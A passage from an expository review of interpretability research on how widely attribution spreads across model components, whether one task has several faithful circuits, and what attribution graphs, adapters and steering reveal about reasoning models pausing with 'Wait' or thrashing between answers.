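The ratio is $n$ if $n$ units contribute equally, and 1 if one unit contributes everything. Contributions of 6, 2, 1 and 1 add up to 10 and their squares add up to 42, so the ratio is $10^2/42$, or about 2.4. One hundred contributions of 0.1 also add up to 10, but their squares add up to only 1, so the ratio is 100.

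The top-$k$ share is the fraction of the summed absolute contributions that comes from the $k$ largest nodes. Four invented graphs show how the two measures behave.

| Contributions | Net total | Participation ratio | Top-1 share | Top-10 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 10 | 2.4 | 60% | 100% |
| 100 of 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| one of 5, 500 of 0.01 | 10 | 4.0 | 50% | 51% |
| two of 2, 500 of 0.1, 500 of −0.1 | 4 | 601 | 2% | 5% |

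When one node contributes 5 and 500 others contribute 0.01 each, the ratio is only 4, although half the credit belongs to the 500 small nodes, because small contributions add almost nothing once squared. The top-$k$ share reveals them, since it barely rises between the largest node and the ten largest. Both measures are misleading when contributions cancel. In the bottom row, two nodes supply the entire net total and the other 1,000 cancel out, yet both measures make the graph look extremely broad.

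In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) calculated the ratio for edge scores in several open models. On the Mary and John task, it was about 51 edges in GPT-2 small and 1,018 in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The ratio is about 20 times as large in Qwen3-4B, whose graph also has about 22 times as many edges (43,993 against 2,041, in a coarser count than that of Hanna and colleagues). In both models, the ratio is between 2% and 3% of all edges. Ratios from graphs of different sizes are therefore hard to compare directly.

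The ratio also depends on how researchers prepare the data. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) applies the formula to eigenvalues, which measure how much a model's internal vectors vary along different directions. At the position where the model makes its decision, the vectors of a Qwen and a Llama model varied almost entirely along one direction, so the ratio was close to 1. This dominance disappeared when the researchers rescaled every dimension to have the same spread.

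Some attributions are concentrated. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports estimated patching scores for a model's components. For pasting clean values into a corrupted run, the middle half of the scores lay within 0.0003 of zero, while the largest reached about 1.2. For pasting corrupted values into a clean run, the scores were more symmetric and mostly within 0.04 of zero. The prompts were the same, so the direction of patching alone changed how the credit appeared to be distributed.

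### One hundred small contributions

Suppose the hundred contributions of 0.1 feed a decision that needs a total of at least 4. Any 40 units are enough, and there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose them. Two sets of 40 can each be sufficient without sharing a unit. Removing either set leaves 60 units with a total of 6, so neither is necessary. To change the decision, a researcher would have to remove at least 61 units.

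Testing the units one at a time would suggest that none matters, since removing any one leaves a total of 9.9. Real circuits can show the same pattern. In circuits that Senthil Kumar found in unmodified models, the median share of edges whose removal alone lowered accuracy by at least 5 percentage points was zero.

Many different circuits can account for the decision because the units total 10 and the decision requires only 4. A circuit that must reproduce the total to within 0.5 needs at least 95 of the hundred units, and any two such circuits share at least 90. So whether the units contain many different circuits or essentially one depends on how closely a circuit must match the model.

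### The subset-sum argument

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that real language models have this kind of freedom. They object to the assumption, which they call the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, that each ability of a model belongs to a single, nearly unique circuit. They propose instead the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis, which holds that a task has several faithful circuits with little overlap. They measure overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined.

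Their theorem rests on three assumptions. Edges must add their outputs to the residual stream without any normalisation. The effect of keeping a set of edges must be close to the sum of their separate effects, an assumption called local linearity. And the model must make its decision with a margin, meaning that the logit of its chosen token exceeds every other logit by at least $\gamma$ on every prompt. Under local linearity, the logits of a circuit $C$ on a prompt $x$ are

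$$z^{C}(x) = z_0(x) + \sum_{e \in C} J_e(x) + r_C(x)$$

where $J_e(x)$ is the contribution of edge $e$ and $r_C(x)$ is a small error. The starting value $z_0(x)$ is the same for every circuit. Chen and colleagues use the full model's logits for it, though these already include the edges' contributions. The choice makes no difference when comparing two circuits, because the starting value cancels.

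The theorem applies to two sets of edges, $A$ and $B$, that overlap little and each form a circuit. If, on every prompt, their summed contributions differ by at most $\delta$ and both circuits' logits stay within $\gamma/2$ of the full model's, where $\gamma$ is the margin, then both circuits always choose the same token as the full model and neither loses accuracy. The limit is half the margin because one logit can fall while another rises. For example, if the correct token leads by 3, its logit can fall by 1.4 while its rival's rises by 1.4, and it still leads by 0.2.

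Chen and colleagues count circuits to argue that such pairs exist. Suppose ten edges each contribute between 0 and 1 to a single score. The edges form 1,024 subsets, but there are only 101 possible totals from 0 to 10 after rounding to the nearest 0.1. By the pigeonhole principle, at least 11 subsets must share a rounded total, even if all ten contributions are different. A further count shows that if enough circuits share a rounded total, two of them must have low overlap.

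The guarantee weakens quickly with more prompts. With two prompts, the ten edges have 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs of totals, far more than the 1,024 subsets, so every subset could have its own pair. In the proof, each attention head and each MLP counts as one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than $10^{47}$ possible circuits. If the output could take ten distinguishable values on each prompt, 47 prompts would allow more patterns than there are circuits. Similar circuits may still be common, since an edge probably has similar effects on similar prompts, but counting alone doesn't prove this. Requiring low overlap makes the condition even stricter.

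A more serious gap is that counting can show that two circuits agree with each other, but they may agree on the wrong answer. In the example with a hundred units, every set of ten totals 1, so all these sets agree perfectly and all fall short of 4. The step from agreement to faithfulness relies on the assumption that a circuit's logits stay close to the full model's. Chen and colleagues state this assumption for every circuit, including one with no edges, which clearly can't perform the task. A sensible reading restricts it to circuits that already work. The theorem then establishes what follows if a model contains two faithful circuits with matching contributions, but only experiments can show that a model contains them.

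Local linearity is also doubtful here, because a linear approximation is most reliable for small changes and the circuits in the experiments typically leave out more than 90% of the edges. Senthil Kumar tested additivity by removing pairs of edges from 48 circuits. Every circuit had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects, and in the median circuit each edge interacted with about seven others. The models had received extra training to make their circuits small, so these figures may not carry over to ordinary models, but they do show that a small circuit need not be additive.

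### Two circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues searched for sheaves, which are circuits that can perform the task with every other edge set to zero. This condition is harder to meet than one where the other edges take values from a corrupted prompt, because those values can still carry useful information. The search uses gradient descent to choose which edges to keep, with an objective that rewards accuracy, sparsity and failure at the task by the edges left out. After finding one sheaf, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

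Chen and colleagues found two sheaves for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the graph. Both were correct on every example. The sheaves shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. The researchers describe this as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. Pairs of sheaves for grammar tests and Python documentation overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and all were at least 91% accurate. Without the penalty, two searches on the Mary and John task overlapped by 18.5%.

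The two sheaves use many of the same heads and MLPs but connect them differently, so they overlap much more in nodes than in edges. They share 64% of the nodes that either uses, mostly because each uses around 70% of all nodes. Random sets of that size would share about 54%.

These results show that very different sets of edges can be sufficient. In the example with a hundred units, removing one set of 40 left enough for the decision. But removing the first sheaf from GPT-2 small lowered accuracy to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing, although 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges were still in place. The second sheaf works in isolation, so either the 96 edges it shares with the first are vital or the thousands of edges outside both sheaves interfere with it.

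Further searches support the idea that the shared edges are important. Across 20 sheaves for the task, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one sheaf, and only 11 appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues emphasise how small this overlap is, at 0.15%. Yet the 11 edges alone achieved over 90% accuracy, and 20 independent sets the size of these sheaves would almost certainly have no edge in common by chance. The union grows whenever a search adds a few incidental edges, so the overlap can be tiny even if a shared core accounts for most of the performance.

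Chen and colleagues reduced this core to three edges that form a single path that runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of one attention head in a late layer, and then to the output. This path alone was correct 86.7% of the time. When they removed its edges from the sheaves, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit with accuracy above 80%.

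The paper argues that none of the three edges is indispensable, because removing any one of them left the full model with at least 99.8% accuracy. Removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, and removing all three made almost no further difference. This is hard to reconcile with local linearity. If the edges made separate contributions that added up, removing the third should have lowered accuracy further.

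The strongest evidence that the model can avoid the core comes from splitting the task. In some prompts the correct name is the first one mentioned, and in others it is the second. When Chen and colleagues searched for circuits separately for each type, they found accurate ones with no core edges. However, each half of the task is easier than the whole, because a circuit can pick the correct name by its position without detecting that the other name is repeated.

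With another search method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the circuits only had to get the choice between names right, and by 34% when they had to reproduce the model's full distribution over next tokens. This fits the theory well, because a circuit that must match more of the model's output has fewer alternatives, as in the example where a total of 10 required 95 of the hundred units.

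Chen and colleagues saw the same low overlap in Pythia-160M, another small model, though its circuits were only about 80% accurate on the Mary and John task.

### Several sufficient circuits, one mechanism

Chen and colleagues conclude that mechanistic explanations of language models are inherently non-canonical, meaning that no single explanation can be singled out as the right one. Their results rule out treating the first faithful circuit a search returns as the only possible explanation, but the model could still have a definite mechanism.

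The example with a hundred units has a definite mechanism, which is to add up all the contributions and compare the total with 4. Similarly, a committee of 100 might need 40 votes to pass a motion. Many different groups of 40 could pass it, but the voting rule is clear. A list of 40 members would be a poor description of that rule, and also of what happened on a day when all 100 voted in favour.

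Running a circuit in isolation has the same limitation. It tests whether some edges could produce the answer on their own, but the model may have used them together with many others. Chen and colleagues point out that their sheaves are present during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. But a set of edges can be active without being a separate mechanism, just as any 40 voters are present in the full committee.

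Two sufficient circuits are more troubling if they work in different ways, as the three-edge and 26-head circuits probably do. No edge in the three-edge circuit feeds the query or key of its attention head, so the head cannot choose where to attend based on the words. It can only average over positions, where "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so it presumably favours "Mary" by lowering the score of whatever names it reads. The 26-head circuit attends to "Mary" and copies it. A prompt that mentions both names twice before the final phrase would remove the difference in counts. If the full model still preferred "Mary", counting could not be its only method.

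*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports this deeper kind of ambiguity. In its experiments, several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal states under intervention. Chen and colleagues note that these experiments used simple models and tasks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also discusses whether an explanation has to be unique. For the hundred units, it hardly matters which 40 a researcher names, because all such sets follow the same rule. The choice matters when circuits lead to different predictions about new inputs, and researchers can use those predictions to choose between the circuits.

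### Breadth that comes from the method

A high participation ratio has many possible causes, and some come from how attribution is measured. A vague output metric is the easiest to rule out because the researcher only has to recalculate the scores with a more specific one. Suppose 100 features each raise the logits of both "Canberra" and "Sydney" by 0.1, and another feature raises only "Canberra" by 3. A graph for the "Canberra" logit has a participation ratio of about 17. In a graph for the difference between the two logits, the shared contributions cancel and the ratio is 1. If the spread disappears when the metric compares specific answers, it came from computation that both answers share.

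Attribution also depends on what can receive credit. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no definite meaning until the researcher specifies the output score, what stays fixed and which inputs are eligible. In one test of next-token attribution, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the credit and the question received 25%. These scores leave out the prompt's influence on that earlier output, so they don't fully explain how the prompt produced the answer.

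Pooling over output token positions can also create breadth. Suppose a model writes a ten-token retraction and each token depends on a different single feature. Each token's graph has a ratio of 1, but adding the ten graphs gives a ratio of 10. Researchers can detect this by calculating the ratio for each output token before pooling. On the input side, keeping positions separate can create breadth, because a feature that is active at 20 positions appears as 20 nodes. If the nodes' contributions are equal and have the same sign, merging them reduces the ratio from 20 to 1 without changing the total credit.

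Error nodes can add breadth because there is one for each MLP layer at each token position. The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has MLPs in 17 layers, so a prompt of 50 tokens produces 850 error nodes. If each contributes a little, the graph looks broad even if the features alone would not. A researcher can check this by measuring the share of credit that comes from errors and repeating the analysis with a more accurate transcoder. Breadth due to errors should shrink as reconstruction improves, while breadth among features the old transcoder already captured should remain.

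Frozen attention is harder to diagnose because the missing step does not appear in the graph. The multiple-choice question about the Second World War is one example. In another prompt, a few features might control where the model attends, while hundreds of weak contributions carry the information it then collects. Researchers can test for this by changing the suspected features twice, once with attention frozen and once with it free to respond. If the output changes only when attention is free, the graph has left out the step that controls the output.

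The feature dictionary can also divide one concept into many features, as it did for the prompts that Haiku completes with "during". Ameisen and colleagues report that features seemed to become less general as transcoders grew larger. In a related problem called feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for American cities can be inactive for New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features.

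If feature splitting is the cause, a smaller dictionary should give a narrower graph for the same output, though it would also capture less of the computation. Across prompts that need the same concept, the active features should change while their combined effect stays about the same. Finally, if the features are fragments of one concept, changing the model along a single direction should reproduce most of the effect of changing all of them. This last test distinguishes a split concept from a group of distinct units that do the same job.

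### Breadth within the model

Such a group can exist in the model itself. Suppose the hundred contributions of 0.1 come from four groups of 25 units, and the units within each group all have the same function. Adding up each group gives four contributions of 2.5 and a participation ratio of 4. The units in a group should receive input from the same sources and push the same targets in the same direction. They should also rise and fall together when the prompt changes. Weakening one unit and strengthening another in the same group by the same amount should leave the output unchanged.

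Grouping features requires some restraint, because any graph looks narrow after enough merging. It is safer to choose the groups based on the features' roles on some prompts and then measure breadth on others, since a researcher may otherwise choose whichever groups make the explanation simple.

With parallel copies, each copy carries out the whole computation. For example, one chain might go from "Dallas" to Texas to "Austin" while a separate chain does the same with other units. Disabling the Texas step in one chain should leave the other chain intact, so the model should still answer "Austin". If there were instead a single chain whose Texas step consisted of many similar features, disabling all of them would break it. The comparison is harder to interpret if another part of the model compensates after an ablation, because that part may have contributed little on the original prompt.

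Parallel paths can contribute different information to the same answer. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues found one path from "plays" and "sport" that promotes sports in general, and another from the name that promotes basketball and suppresses football. Ablating the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the "basketball" logit but a smaller effect on the other path. If the paths had been copies of each other, ablating one should have made little difference to the answer.

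This example also shows why counting the necessary parts is a poor way to measure the size of a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too strict a condition when several mechanisms work in parallel, because a mechanism can contribute to an answer even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

Attribution may also be spread because many features each supply different, weak evidence. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features works out that the answer ends in 5 and another estimates its size. Suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. Only the last digit changed, so the two sets carried different information. If the second set had duplicated the whole calculation, the answer would have stayed 95.

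Some of this division is unavoidable, given how features work. Suppose one feature tried to detect every pair of digits that adds up to 5. Before the threshold, its input is a sum $u(a) + v(b)$, with one term for each digit. Then

$$[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]$$

because both sides contain the same four terms. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both exceed the threshold, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must exceed it as well, so the feature also responds to a wrong sum. As Ameisen and colleagues explain, a model made of such units needs intermediate features for narrower cases, and the lookup features in their addition graphs are examples. Even a simple rule such as addition can therefore require many features.

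The best way to distinguish separate pieces of weak evidence from copies or groups of similar units is to change the prompt so that only some of the evidence still applies. In the basketball example, a researcher could keep "plays the sport of" and replace Michael Jordan with a tennis player. Contributions that favour sports in general should remain, while those specific to basketball should disappear. If the units are copies or similar to each other, they should all change together. Removing random units is less informative, because a hundred duplicates and a hundred unrelated clues can both lose 60 members before the total drops below 4.

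## Attribution graphs of models that pause or retract an answer

Researchers have traced the pause more fully than the other two events in answer revision. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account, examining why a reasoning model writes "Wait". A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers, and "Wait" is one of the words that typically mark a pause in it.

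### Learning only what training changed

The study compares two models with 7 billion parameters each, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the reasoning model by training a copy of the base model on 800,000 samples from its larger R1 model.

An ordinary transcoder imitates everything an MLP does. Hu and colleagues instead trained transcoders to supply only the difference between the two models' MLPs, and they call these transcoder adapters. At each layer the adapter $T$ runs alongside the base model's MLP, so that

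$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x)$$

$$T(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, a(x) + b_{\text{dec}} \qquad a(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. If the base MLP adds 5 along some direction and the reasoning model's MLP adds 7, the adapter has to supply only 2. Where the two MLPs agree, it needs no active features at all.

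Reproducing this difference takes far fewer active features than reproducing a whole MLP. The adapters have 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, about 229,000 in total. The adapter that Hu and colleagues used for their graphs had an average of 1.4 active features per layer on each token, compared with 20 to 200 for a typical full transcoder.

The researchers trained the adapters to match the reasoning model's predictions and internal vectors. They also used a bridging loss, which penalises any change in the final prediction when one model's internal state at a randomly chosen layer is passed to the other model for the remaining layers. Without this loss, the internal vectors still matched well, but predictions got worse when the researchers mixed layers from the two models. Closely matching the vectors therefore does not guarantee that later layers will use them in the same way.

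The complete replacement model combines the reasoning model's attention heads and embeddings with the base model's MLPs, and adds the adapter. Any changes that reasoning training made to attention are therefore already in the model and never appear as features. To check that the attention heads and embeddings didn't produce the reasoning behaviour by themselves, Hu and colleagues tested the model without an adapter. Its responses averaged about 1,200 tokens across four benchmarks and showed little sign of reasoning. With an adapter, responses reached the reasoning model's usual length, ranging from about 4,000 tokens on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, to 13,000 on the 2025 AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added.

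The adapters also matched the reasoning model's most likely next token more often than the hybrid did. The hybrid's prediction differed on 28.5% of tokens, while the adapters' differed on between 13.6% and 9.2%, depending on how many features they used. Retraining all the MLP weights on the same kind of data only lowered this to 8.5%, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from the data. However, about 8% of responses from the adapter used for the graphs broke down into repetitive text, compared with 0.2% for the reasoning model.

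### A "Wait" after the right answer

The nodes of an adapter graph are tokens, adapter features and output scores, while the base model's computation takes place inside the edges. In an ordinary graph, an edge carries only a direct effect through the residual stream and fixed attention. In an adapter graph, the effect can also pass through any number of base-model MLPs. Because these are nonlinear, the edges are no longer exact. Hu and colleagues estimate them with relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through each layer according to fixed rules. The graph shows what training changed, which may be only a small part of how the model produces a token.

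The graph needs no error nodes because the researchers used the replacement model to generate the response. It therefore explains the replacement model's output, and it applies to the original reasoning model only as far as the two models work alike.

The main example is the first problem of the 2025 AIME, which asks for the sum of all bases $b > 9$ in which 17 divides 97. In base $b$ these numbers are $b + 7$ and $9b + 7$. Since $9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56$, the number $b + 7$ must divide 56, so $b$ can only be 21 or 49. After about 1,100 tokens of working, the model correctly wrote that the sum was 70, but its most likely next token was "Wait".

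The largest contributors to "Wait" were what Hu and colleagues call hesitation output features, which directly promote words of hesitation. Very few other adapter features fed into them. Some of their input came from template features, which respond to the formatting of the prompt, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. The rest came from the tokens through the base model. Earlier hesitation words in the response also contributed directly to "Wait", which is consistent with induction, the known tendency of language models to continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text.

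Formatting markers are the same in every conversation, so template features can't indicate whether 70 is right. They may act as a constant signal that the model is in a setting where it should reason at length.

The graph showed no meaningful attribution from the "70", and no adapter features that checked the answer or expressed uncertainty. Hu and colleagues saw similar graphs when the model wrote "Wait" midway through its working, and when a typo in the prompt seemed to confuse it. On this evidence, the pause looks more like a habit that reasoning training added than a response to a detected mistake.

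The missing attribution from "70" is fairly good evidence that the model did not check that number. Even if the base model's MLPs had done the check without it appearing in the graph, some attribution should have passed through them to the token they were checking. The graph is less informative about attention, because a method that holds attention patterns fixed would miss any effect the number had on the pause by changing where a head attended. A simple test would be to replace 70 with a wrong total and measure how much more likely "Wait" becomes.

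The example also involves a correct answer, so it can't show how the model responds to an error. A model might pause by default after most answers and still have a separate mechanism for errors.

### Removing and adding the hesitation features

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the two kinds of feature control hesitation in general. They counted a feature as a hesitation output feature if "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens it promoted most, which gave 4,812 features. They counted a feature as a template feature if at least 80% of the examples that activated it most strongly were at the same position in the conversation format, which gave another 811. Together these 5,623 features make up 2.4% of the adapter.

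They removed these groups from the full adapter, and also added them to the hybrid, which had almost no hesitation of its own.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Hesitation output features removed | 1.5 |
| Both groups removed | 0.5 |
| Hybrid with template features only | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation output features only | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

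Removing both groups also cut the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Together, the two changes reduced uses of "wait" from roughly 43 per response to about two. As a control, the researchers removed or added random features, and even 50,000 of them had less effect than the 5,623 selected features. This was a demanding comparison, because a random set of 50,000 would probably contain about 1,000 hesitation output features.

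The researchers acknowledge that they chose most of these features because they promote hesitation words, so removing them is a less informative test than adding features to the hybrid. Adding one group alone raised the rate to 0.2, and adding the other alone raised it to 1.5. Adding both raised it to 8.2, compared with the roughly 1.7 expected if their effects simply added up.

A threshold could produce this kind of interaction. Suppose a hesitation feature becomes active only when its input exceeds 2, and on some token it receives 1.5 from the base model and 1 from template features. It would then be active only because of the template features' contribution. Template features would have little effect without hesitation features to activate. If each group were tested separately on the hybrid, template features would therefore seem hardly to matter, even though they account for most of the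 rate when the hesitation features are already present.

The two groups don't fully account for normal hesitation either, since 8.2 is well above the full adapter's 5.5. Hu and colleagues brought the rate back to normal by adding another 5,000 features that are active just before hesitation words. This did not change response length, and they suggest that the additional features vary the phrases the model continues with.

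### Pauses and accuracy

If the pauses mainly served to catch errors, removing them should lower the model's accuracy. Hu and colleagues removed both groups of features and reran the four benchmarks. Responses shrank by more than half, for example from 7,200 to 3,200 tokens on AMC23, another mathematics competition. Accuracy did not change on AMC23, MATH500 or GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but it fell from 26% to 20% on the 2025 AIME.

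The drop on the AIME might mean that pauses help on harder problems, but the benchmark has only 30 questions. The model attempted each one ten times, so the drop amounts to about 18 of 300 attempts. On the other three benchmarks, most pauses evidently did not affect whether the final answer was right. The model may have paused over answers that were already correct, or it may be able to correct itself without saying "wait".

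The researchers also applied the intervention to the original reasoning model. It has no adapter features to remove, so they added copies of all 5,623 features with their outputs reversed. If a feature with activation $a$ writes $a\,d$ to the residual stream, a copy that writes $-a\,d$ cancels it, which has the same effect as deleting the feature. At full strength, the reversed copies made the text incoherent, but at half strength they shortened responses with only a slight loss of accuracy.

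This is useful evidence that the features describe something in the reasoning model itself and not just in its copy. It is weaker evidence about the details, since the intervention worked only at half strength and response length is a fairly crude measure. Hu and colleagues also recalculated feature activations from each model's internal vectors. The features tended to respond to the same inputs in the reasoning model as in the adapter, and the match with the base model was weaker, which supports the first conclusion.

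### Two kinds of feature, thousands of units

Hesitation involves 5,623 features, which fall into two kinds by function. A method that looks for a handful of important features would probably miss this simple description, because it depends on what the features have in common.

The figure of 5,623 counts every feature in the dictionary that met the criteria, over all contexts, so it doesn't measure the breadth of a single graph. On a typical token, an average of 1.4 adapter features are active per layer, or about 39 across the whole model, so the number of hesitation output features behind any one "Wait" is likely to be a few dozen at most. A behaviour can involve thousands of features across many prompts and still have a fairly compact graph on each of them. The published description of the graph for "Wait" gives no participation ratio or top-$k$ share, so we can't tell from it how widely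 credit was spread in that graph.

The large count also depends on the criteria. A feature that promotes "but" may have more to do with ordinary sentence structure than with doubt. Hu and colleagues showed that the whole set of 5,623 features is enough to produce frequent hesitation and that removing the set nearly eliminates hesitation. They did not show that all the features are needed, and a much smaller subset might have the same effects.

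It is also unclear whether the hesitation output features are interchangeable, since they have similar outputs by definition but may respond to different things. One could be active after a final answer and another after a doubtful step in the algebra. In that case, merging them into one node would hide the part of the mechanism that determines when the model pauses. Recording which features are active at each "Wait" across many prompts would help to test this.

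The graph has no nodes for much of that decision. Most of the input to the hesitation features comes from base-model computation, which the method includes only in the edges, and the changes to attention are unexplained. The study also covers only one pair of models, and the reasoning model in that pair learned by imitating a larger one. The causes of pausing may differ in larger models that develop their reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

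The graph stops at "Wait", so it also doesn't show how the model would choose a new answer. Studying this would require an example in which the model commits to a wrong answer, pauses, and then gives another. A graph of the difference between the two answers' logits, at the point where the model writes the new answer, could show what favoured it.

### Signals that precede the pause

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies what the base model contributes to backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning or a candidate answer and tries something else. It uses Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it.

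Ward and colleagues looked for a direction in the residual stream that makes backtracking more likely. They took the average internal vector at positions shortly before backtracking and subtracted the average over all comparable positions:

$$v = \text{mean}(x \text{ before backtracking}) - \text{mean}(x \text{ overall})$$

They then steered the model by adding a multiple of $v$ to its residual stream while it generated text. Steering worked best with vectors from layer 10, taken 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

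The vector worked even when they calculated it from the base model's activations on the same text. This version had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the vector from the reasoning model, and it made the reasoning model output "wait" and "hmm" about as often. But neither vector made the base model backtrack. So the base model already represents something that reasoning training later connected to backtracking. This is consistent with the graph from Hu and colleagues, where hesitation features get most of their input from the base model. The two studies used different model families, but they are not fully independent because Jake Ward worked on both.

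If a useful signal is present at the start of the sentence that states an answer, the model may already be likely to pause before it writes the answer. That would help explain why the "70" received no meaningful credit. However, the best place to extract a steering vector isn't necessarily where the model's next step is determined.

Ward and colleagues found that this direction was present throughout the text, often where no backtracking followed, and that backtracking sometimes occurred without it, so the direction alone does not determine when the model backtracks. It also did not directly promote the word "wait", so its effect must depend on later computation. Steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. The researchers suggest that the model combines several such signals to decide when to backtrack, but they had not identified the others.

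In one of their controls, adding random noise to the model's activations also made it write "wait" noticeably more often, though less often than the chosen vector did, and the text remained coherent. In any such steering experiment, an increase in "wait" is therefore weak evidence that the intervention acts on a specific mechanism, unless the increase clearly exceeds the effect of noise.

### Features for and against "wait"

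Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, scored individual features in the same pair of Llama models. They used a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that reconstructs the internal vectors of two models from one shared set of features. Theirs had 32,768 features and covered the residual stream after layer 15. The metric $M$ was the total probability of the various spellings of "wait". For each feature they used attribution patching to estimate how much that probability would fall if they set the feature to zero:

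$$\hat{m}_j = f_j\,(v_j \cdot \nabla_x M)$$

where $f_j$ is the feature's activation, $v_j$ is its direction in the reasoning model and $\nabla_x M$ is the gradient of the metric at the last token before "wait". They averaged the scores over 620 responses, each of which stopped just before its first "wait", and examined the 50 highest and 50 lowest features.

The highest-scoring features were mostly active around backtracking, on words such as "wait" and "but". The lowest-scoring features, which make "wait" less likely, were more varied. Some were active when the model was concluding, including one that was active on the final answer to a mathematics problem. Others were associated with starting again from an earlier step. The lowest group had more features specific to the reasoning model than the highest group did, so training seems to have added ways to suppress "wait" as well as ways to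 produce it.

The graph from Hu and colleagues is better suited to finding what promotes "Wait" than what normally prevents it. A model could also pause because a feature that favours finishing becomes inactive, and attribution graphs leave out inactive features. Comparing prompts where the model pauses with prompts where it doesn't would help reveal such a feature.

Steering gave mixed support for the labels. On a prompt about three primes that sum to 100, strongly amplifying many of the top features produced little except repeated "wait", while suppressing them removed the word. Troitskii and colleagues suspect that these features only promote the word. Among the features with more interesting effects, one sent the model back to its initial approach and another made it repeat that it didn't know.

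They then steered four features, one at a time, on 100 problems from MATH500, for the first 100 tokens of each response.

| Feature, by its effect on the primes prompt | Group | Accuracy (81% without steering) | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concluding | Lowest 50 | 84% | +28% |
| Returning to the initial approach | Lowest 50 | 81% | +39% |
| Expressing uncertainty | Lowest 50 | 79% | +21% |
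| Recalling unrelated knowledge | Highest 50 | 61% | +45% |

All four features made responses longer, even the one that had led the model to conclude on the primes prompt, so a label based on one prompt may be a poor guide to what a feature does on other prompts. The one feature from the highest group, which had made the model recall unrelated knowledge, lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. The uncertainty feature left accuracy close to its usual level, so there is no sign that amplifying it improved correction.

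These results don't measure how concentrated the mechanism is. Troitskii and colleagues chose to inspect 100 features, and the top 50 could account for nearly all the credit or very little of it. The scores also come from one layer and one token position. The researchers leave for future work the task of building a circuit that shows how features in different layers depend on each other.

### Answer thrashing

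In the studies so far, a model could pause without changing its answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model, describes the model going back and forth between two answers during training, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In the published example, the model had to find the area S of a triangle. It correctly worked out that −½S = −12, so S is 24, but it kept writing 48. It retracted 48 several times and wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", but finally submitted 48.

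The cause appears to be a mistake in the training data. The answer key for this problem wrongly listed 48, so training had rewarded the model for giving that answer. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with incorrect answer keys, and concluded that a memorised answer was conflicting with the model's own working.

Anthropic applied an attribution graph to this transcript. The graph traced the "48" back to a feature for saying 48, which was already active while the model was reading the problem. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activations in words. When applied to a token from the problem statement, the oracle described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer was 48. Both results fit the idea that the model recognised the problem and recalled the wrong answer before working through it.

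This is the closest thing to a published attribution graph of spontaneous answer revision, and Anthropic traced the revision to a single identifiable feature. The brief description doesn't give the feature's share of the total attribution, so its path may or may not have been numerically dominant. It also doesn't include a test in which suppressing the feature allowed the model to settle on 24.

Even if the feature fully explains why 48 kept returning, it does not explain why the model kept rejecting that answer. The model had already produced 24 in its written working, so it could have compared the two numbers there. Kamath and colleagues found attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to a match or mismatch between a stated answer and the question, and similar heads might contribute here. The natural way to investigate this would be to graph the word "NO" after one of the 48s.

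The same system card reports features for panic, frustration and admitting a mistake, which were active in some thrashing transcripts. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no visible distress, so it is not specific to thrashing. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, and their activity alone doesn't show that they influenced either answer.

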